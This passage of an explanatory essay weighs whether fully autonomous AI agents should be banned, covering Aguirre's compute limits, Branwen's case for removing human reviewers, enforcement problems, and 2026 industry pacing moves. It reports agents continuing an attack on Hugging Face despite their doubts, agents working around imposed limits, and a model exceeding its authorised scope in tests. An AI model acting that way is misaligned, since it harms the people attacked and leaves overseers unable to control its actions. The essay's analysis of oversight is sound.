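Aguirre therefore proposes limits on the computing power that companies can use to train and run models. He also wants developers to be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, but protected from this liability for systems that are more limited and easier to control. His opposition is conditional. The Keep the Future Human website says that nobody should build the dangerous combination "until we can guarantee they are secure". Nobody can yet guarantee this for any system as complex as a modern model, so in practice the condition may amount to a ban for a long time.

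### Reasons to take the person out

Opponents of a ban can point to the poor record of human reviewers, including the testers in Anthropic's experiment who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. People also slow a system down. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first written before the language model GPT-3 appeared, gives the example of high-speed trading. If a person takes up half the time of each decision, the system can never run more than twice as fast, however much its software improves.

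Branwen also describes how the human role in chess teams changed. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

A human reviewer makes an agent's results more accurate only if she catches more errors than she introduces. This means *f* × *c* must be greater than *r*, where *f* is the share of cases the agent gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors she catches, and *r* is the share of all cases in which she introduces a new error. If a refund agent is wrong 2% of the time and a clerk catches 13.6% of its errors, her review improves accuracy only if she adds fewer than about 27 errors per 10,000 cases. In chess, humans working with engines eventually introduced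 more errors than they caught.

Falling below it is a good reason to stop asking the clerk to approve every refund, but the shop doesn't have to remove all checks. It can cap payments, use an automated reviewer, hold payments for an hour and have the clerk check a sample. The case for such limits is stronger when agents act quickly. Branwen cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses mounted before people could find the problem and intervene. Nobody could have approved each trade, but software can halt trading when losses pass a threshold.

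Branwen also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. It can also choose to do nothing, so in principle it should always be able to match a tool. Branwen recognises that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act. Some agents continued the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face despite their own doubts, which suggests that an agent skilled at acting won't necessarily hold back when it should.

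Branwen's prediction that agents will outcompete tools has held up well, since the leading AI companies now sell agents and many users have switched off their permission prompts. But the prediction is about what people will want, and people can want products that harm others. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow adoption, though he expects the pressure to remain.

### Could anyone enforce a ban?

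A law banning fully autonomous agents would have to define them, which is hard because "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent found. A definition based on writing code would cover harmless tools but miss a refund agent connected to a million-dollar account. It would be easier to require that every agent run inside limits it cannot change, with an off switch outside its control. An inspector could test both, but the breaches of 2026 suggest limits that pass inspection could still fail against an agent that keeps trying to get around them.

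Enforcement is a separate problem. Aguirre thinks governments could verify limits on computing power because only a few companies make specialised AI chips. Such limits could restrict the training of more capable models, but they would be much less effective against someone who connected an existing model to new tools.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models that only answer questions, but predicts that people would build agents anyway. By then, the models would be much better at planning, so the first agents built on them could be more dangerous. The essay therefore raises the possibility of speeding up agent research and slowing down the models' planning ability, so that influential agents arrive before the models are that good at planning. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the restrictions would achieve nothing before they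 failed. A few years' delay could be valuable if companies used it to build better safeguards, and speeding up agent research would give up that time.

A ban also doesn't have to stop every hobbyist to be useful. If the most dangerous agents need models that only a few companies can train, regulators could concentrate on those companies. Enforcement would become harder if one of them released such a model for anyone to download.

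### The shelved model and the calls to slow down

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This is close to the failure in Mitchell and colleagues' narrower definition, where an agent exceeds the limits people have set. It also suggests that better models don't automatically become better at respecting limits, as Bengio and colleagues fear, although it isn't evidence that the model wanted to preserve itself or seize power. For supporters of autonomy within limits, the episode shows that a company can find such a problem before release and act on it. Outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was without knowing how often the model exceeded its scope.

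The decision is a small counterexample to Branwen's argument, since competition did not force OpenAI to release the model. But OpenAI had begun rolling out an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, that same month, and postponing one product is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up agents.

Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would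 delay its next training run.

These proposals concern how quickly models improve and don't settle how independently an agent should work. While Amodei was calling for slower progress, Anthropic was making auto mode the default for more of its customers. The two are compatible because a company can give today's agents more freedom within enforced limits while delaying models it doesn't yet know how to limit.

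The calls for pacing come closest to Aguirre's position, but he wants governments to set binding limits on computing power, while Amodei, Altman and their competitors have so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments. A company that keeps its promise to slow down could lose customers to one that doesn't, the pressure Branwen described. Outside evaluators could help by showing competitors whether a company had kept its promise, if they could publish their findings.
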